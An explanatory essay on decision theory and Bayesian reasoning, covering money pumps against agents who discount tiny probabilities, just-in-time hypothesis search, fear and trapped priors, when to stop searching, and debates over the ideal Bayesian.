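Philosophers discuss ignoring small probabilities mainly because of cases like Pascal's Mugging. A stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. He is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that paying may still have the higher expected value. If the reasoner sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, the stranger can raise his offer until paying has the higher expected value. Some philosophers therefore treat every probability below a threshold as zero. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, examines several ways to do this.

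Deleting improbable outcomes can make the worse of two gambles look better. Suppose the threshold is 3%. One gamble gives a 50% chance of \$10 and a 1% chance of \$100, and another gives 49% and 2%. The second is better, but deleting the \$100 prizes leaves the first worth \$5 and the second \$4.90. A more careful rule, Stochastic Discounting, applies the threshold to the probability of winning at least each amount. Both gambles have a 51% chance of at least \$10, so the rule values both at \$5.10 and breaks the tie by ordinary expected value, which favours the second.

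This rule still violates the Independence axiom. If a reasoner prefers one gamble to another, the axiom requires her to keep that preference when each gamble is mixed with the same third one. Mixing lowers the probabilities of the original outcomes, so a loss that was too likely to ignore can fall below the threshold.

### The Independence Money Pump

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money pump as a situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something she could have kept for free, although she knew in advance what decisions she would face. Kosonen presents one for Stochastic Discounting, here with a threshold of 2%:

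| Prospect | Result | Value to the discounter |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | \$0 |
| B | 50% chance of \$1, 50% chance of losing \$1,000,000 | about −\$500,000 |
| C | \$1 | \$1 |
| A with probability 2%, otherwise C | 98% chance of \$1 | 98 cents |
| B with probability 2%, otherwise C | 99% chance of \$1, 1% chance of losing \$1,000,000 | 99 cents |

The discounter prefers A to B, but she prefers the mixture containing B to the one containing A, because the chance of the large loss is now below her threshold. An exploiter can use this as follows:

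1. She starts with the mixture of B and C. The exploiter offers to exchange it for a copy that leaves her half a cent poorer whatever happens.
2. If she refuses, they wait to see whether she gets B or C. If she gets B, he offers to exchange it for A at no charge.
3. She works out beforehand what she would do then. She would take A, so refusing the first offer effectively gives her the mixture of A and C, which she values at 98 cents.
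4. She values the slightly worse copy at about 98.5 cents, so she accepts the first offer.

If she had refused both offers, she would have been half a cent richer in every case. She has also paid to lose the option to exchange B for A.

She could avoid paying by planning to refuse both offers and sticking to the plan. Kosonen replies that she would then have to turn down A and keep an even chance of losing a million dollars, for the sake of one dollar. The same argument applies however large the loss is. Another version of the rule measures gains and losses relative to what the agent already has. This version avoids the problem if she starts with the mixture of B and C, but not if the mixture is one of several options she is offered.

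### Restoring the loss later

Suppose a just-in-time reasoner leaves the million-dollar loss out of her calculations while its probability is 1%. Getting B raises the probability to 50%, and she then puts the loss back in. If she foresees this, she is in the same position as the discounter and pays the half cent. If she doesn't, she refuses the first offer because she sees no reason to pay, and takes A for free if she gets B.

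She therefore escapes this money pump, but a seller can exploit her in another way. She starts with the mixture of A and C and pays half a cent to replace A with B, since she values the new mixture a cent higher. One time in fifty she gets B, takes the loss into account, and willingly pays \$100,000 to get A back. The seller makes about \$2,000 per round on average. By Gustafsson's definition, this is a money pump only if she knew what decisions she would face. If the loss had never occurred to her, she was ignorant but not irrational, an excuse she doesn't have if she knew about the loss and set it aside.

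She can avoid this by considering the stakes as well as the probability before she ignores a possibility. A 1% chance of losing \$1,000,000 is an expected loss of \$10,000, far more than the cent she hopes to gain, and working this out takes only a moment.

But then she has to face the mugger again, because his stakes are enormous. If she treats no prize as too improbable to matter, she accepts what Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call recklessness. For example, she may have to give up a guaranteed 100 more years of life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vastly longer life. Kosonen adds that agents who put no limit on the value of outcomes are also open to money pumps. But setting a limit, when combined with the view that an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's well-being, can lead her to prefer options that are worse for some people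 and better for nobody.

The just-in-time reasoner can turn the mugger away without considering his prize. She already believes that strangers sometimes lie for money, which explains his behaviour well, so nothing prompts her to take his story seriously. But the same policy could lead her to dismiss a true warning, since she also knows that people sometimes raise false alarms.

### Dangers that give no warning

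Sempere limits his claim to possibilities whose probability "rises continuously" before they happen, which he says might give the reasoner some time to deal with them.

Suppose a reasoner expects a border incident in 10% of months, and this has been right for ten years. Then, as a war approaches, there is an incident every month. If she checks her predictions with the gambler's scheme, starting a fresh uniform benchmark every month, the alarm goes off within seven months. To be ready for the war, she needs a warning period long enough to notice that her predictions are failing, think of the war hypothesis and prepare.

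Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and comes without warning, and the reasoner's only hypothesis is that it cannot happen. Each quiet year fits this hypothesis slightly better than it fits the truth, and 50 quiet years in a row are 1.65 times as likely under her hypothesis as under the truth. Her alarm does not go off during those years, although a disaster had a 39% chance of happening. When one does happen, it refutes her hypothesis, but by then she can no longer prepare.

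In this case she should not base her actions on her stated hypotheses alone. Even Laplace's rule, which uses no information about the danger except the past record, gives a disaster a probability of 1/52 after 50 quiet years. This is about twice the true figure, but much more useful than zero. However, she can apply the rule only if she knows which disaster to count. For a disaster she has never thought of, she has only the catch-all, which can justify savings, spare capacity and reversible choices, but not a specific precaution such as a flood wall.

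She could also leave the probability of unknown dangers open and prepare for the worst case, as an infra-Bayesian agent would. This is a form of ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that under general conditions such agents are open to money pumps too. Unlike standard arguments by backward induction, theirs does not assume that an agent who has made one irrational choice expects to choose rationally afterwards.

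### The man who was bitten by a dog

Sempere also applies his theory to fear. A dog bites a man whose only hypothesis is "dogs are fine". People tell him it was a freak accident, but he looks for other explanations and finds the hypothesis that dogs bite at some unknown rate. After $n$ encounters with one bite, Laplace's rule gives a probability of $2/(n+2)$ that the next encounter ends in a bite.

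To halve this probability, he needs about $n$ more encounters without a bite. But by his own estimate, $n$ more encounters will bring about two bites. The chance that none of them ends in a bite is

$$\frac{n}{n+2}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n+3}\cdots\frac{2n-1}{2n+1}=\frac{n+1}{2(2n+1)}$$

which is close to one in four. Sempere concludes that the man may do best to avoid dogs, which leaves his fear in place.

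Suppose the bite came at his tenth encounter and he would be happy to meet dogs if the risk were at most 5%. His estimate is now 1/6, and he needs 28 more encounters without a bite to lower it to 5%. He thinks he has only a 7% chance of getting through them unbitten, and expects between four and five bites along the way. If dogs actually bite once in a thousand encounters, his true chance is 97%.

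His fear also depends on how much weight he gives the freak-accident hypothesis. A bite at the tenth encounter is about nine times as probable under the unknown rate as under a rate of one in a thousand. With equal priors, the unknown rate has a probability of 90% after the bite. But if other people's experience had made the freak-accident hypothesis 100 times as probable as the unknown rate beforehand, the freak-accident hypothesis would still have a probability of 92% afterward. He could learn more at little risk by watching other people's dogs.

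Sempere uses this to explain what Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, calls a trapped prior. In Alexander's account, the brain combines raw sensation with prior expectation before we are aware of either. A man with a strong enough fear of dogs therefore experiences a calm Rottweiler as terrifying, and this experience strengthens his fear.

Correct Bayesian updating cannot produce this result. A prior affects how far a belief moves, but if calm behaviour is more likely from a friendly dog, it always counts in favour of friendliness. Alexander does not specify the error exactly, but treating a conclusion as new data would be enough to cause it. Suppose the man remembers 99 of the last 100 dogs as dangerous. The next dog is calm, which is five times as likely if it is friendly, so the probability that this dog is dangerous falls from 99% to 95%. If he counts it as 0.95 of a dangerous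 dog, his estimate for dogs in general falls slightly, to 98.96%, but if he remembers it as a dangerous dog, his estimate rises to 99.01%.

Avoidance and distorted perception predict different things when the man can't stay away from dogs. If he is still afraid only because he has been avoiding evidence, an hour in a room with a calm Rottweiler should reduce his fear. Alexander says that such treatment tended to fail or make phobias worse, and that therapists now start with pictures and work up to real dogs. If Alexander is right, Sempere's calculation explains why people who avoid dogs stay afraid of them, but not why people stay afraid after good experiences with dogs.

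The just-in-time loop could explain part of this differently. The hypothesis "dogs are dangerous, but they usually hold back" predicts calm encounters well enough that the man never looks for a better hypothesis. However, this does not explain why a good encounter would increase his fear.

### How long to search

A reasoner should search for another hour if the expected gain is greater than the cost. Let $q$ be her initial probability that there is a better hypothesis she could find, $h$ the chance that an hour's search finds it if there is, $G$ what it would be worth to her, and $c$ the cost of an hour. After $k$ hours without success, the probability that there is something to find has fallen to

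$$q_k=\frac{q\,(1-h)^k}{q\,(1-h)^k+1-q}$$

and she should continue as long as $h\,q_k\,G>c$.

Suppose a shopkeeper's forecasts have started to fail, and a better hypothesis would save her \$200. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she could find one. If she could, each hour of searching would have a 20% chance of turning it up. Her time is worth \$10 an hour.

| Hours without success | Probability that there is something to find | Expected gain from the next hour |
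|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | \$20.00 |
| 1 | 44% | \$17.78 |
| 2 | 39% | \$15.61 |
| 3 | 34% | \$13.54 |
| 4 | 29% | \$11.62 |
| 5 | 25% | \$9.87 |

She should give up after five hours and use the forecasts she has. If waiting also costs her money, for instance because she can't place orders in the meantime, she should add that cost to $c$ and stop sooner.

Under this rule, a failure of her current hypotheses is a reason to search because it raises $q$, but a large $G$ can be reason enough without one. Suppose her forecasts are fine and she thinks there is only a 1% chance that a better hypothesis exists and that she could find it, but finding it would be worth \$100,000 because it would reveal a disaster she could prevent. The first hour of searching then has an expected gain of \$200, and she should search for up to 14 hours. Searching because $G$ is large is the best answer to dangers that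 give no warning, though it again relies on limiting how large $G$ can be.

With Levin search, higher stakes justify only a few more phases, because each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. Suppose a dollar buys an hour on a computer that runs a billion steps per second, and each phase has a 10% chance of finding a hypothesis worth \$200. The search is worthwhile through phase 46, which costs almost \$20. If the hypothesis were worth \$20,000, six more phases would be worthwhile.

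The difficulty for the reasoner is choosing $q$, which means assigning a number to part of the catch-all. She can check the number roughly against how often her past searches found anything. Calculating it more carefully also takes time, so at some point she has to guess.

### Should people imitate the ideal Bayesian?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that people should use the ideal Bayesian as a model at all. In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), he accepts Bayesian statistics as a method but rejects the view that the ideal explains what good reasoning is. He compares it to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a giant table. If the table held the best action for every possible input over the next million years, the machine would behave like a superintelligence without doing anything like thinking. Ngo argues that a Solomonoff inductor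 similarly simulates every possible universe, so we shouldn't expect studying it to teach us much about reasoning.

He makes the practical point through a dialogue in which Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes to ignore old evidence, consider every sceptical hypothesis, describe the whole universe in each one, and stop testing her ideas by making predictions, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from such tests. Bob, who defends Bayesianism, has to reject each proposal. He recommends starting from base rates and updating often, and Alice replies that people who are not Bayesians do this too.

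Several readers defended the ideal. One compared it to the Carnot engine, which sets the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines and which a designer should know about even though nobody can build one. Another described how the ideal helped him find a fault in a company's spelling checker. He realised that the code was in effect combining a prior with evidence, and saw no good reason for two of its exponents to differ. This led him to discover that the test data overlapped with the training data.

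A third reader pointed out that science often uses infinite limits, as in thermodynamics. Ngo replied that he knew no general rule for which abstractions are useful. In thermodynamics, though, we can estimate how far a system with finitely many particles departs from the limit, and no algorithm can do this for approximations of Solomonoff induction. The regret bound for a finite mixture doesn't require such an estimate, so a reasoner can use it without believing anything about the infinite ideal.

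Another reply was that Bayesian models are useful fictions for describing agents that pursue goals, as in economics. Ngo thinks this works for simple models, but that in complicated cases most of the insight comes from studying how the agents actually think. He finds even the phrase "boundedly rational" misleading and compares using it to studying infinitely large animals to learn about "boundedly sized" ones.

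Much of Alice's trouble comes from copying the ideal without having its resources. For example, the ideal can ignore old evidence only because it had every hypothesis from the start. A commenter also raised the problem behind Sempere's loop, which is that formal Bayesianism gives no signal to look for a new framework.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* makes a related distinction between using Bayesian methods as tools and treating Bayesianism as a law that all correct reasoning must obey. A reasoner can use the loop because it predicts well without accepting that law.

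In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Ngo went further, arguing that ideal reasoning should allow degrees of truth between true and false, and that we should reason with models instead of separate propositions. One commenter replied that vague words just have fuzzy category boundaries, which Bayesians can handle with standard models of clusters. Another defended Ngo, saying that language is so vague and dependent on context that no rewording removes the problem. The objection to propositions has little force against hypotheses that assign a probability to every observation, because these are already models. Vagueness is a more serious problem, since someone has to decide what counts as an observation. A man who fears dogs may agree with his neighbour on the probability of a bite and still disagree about whether a puppy's nip was one.
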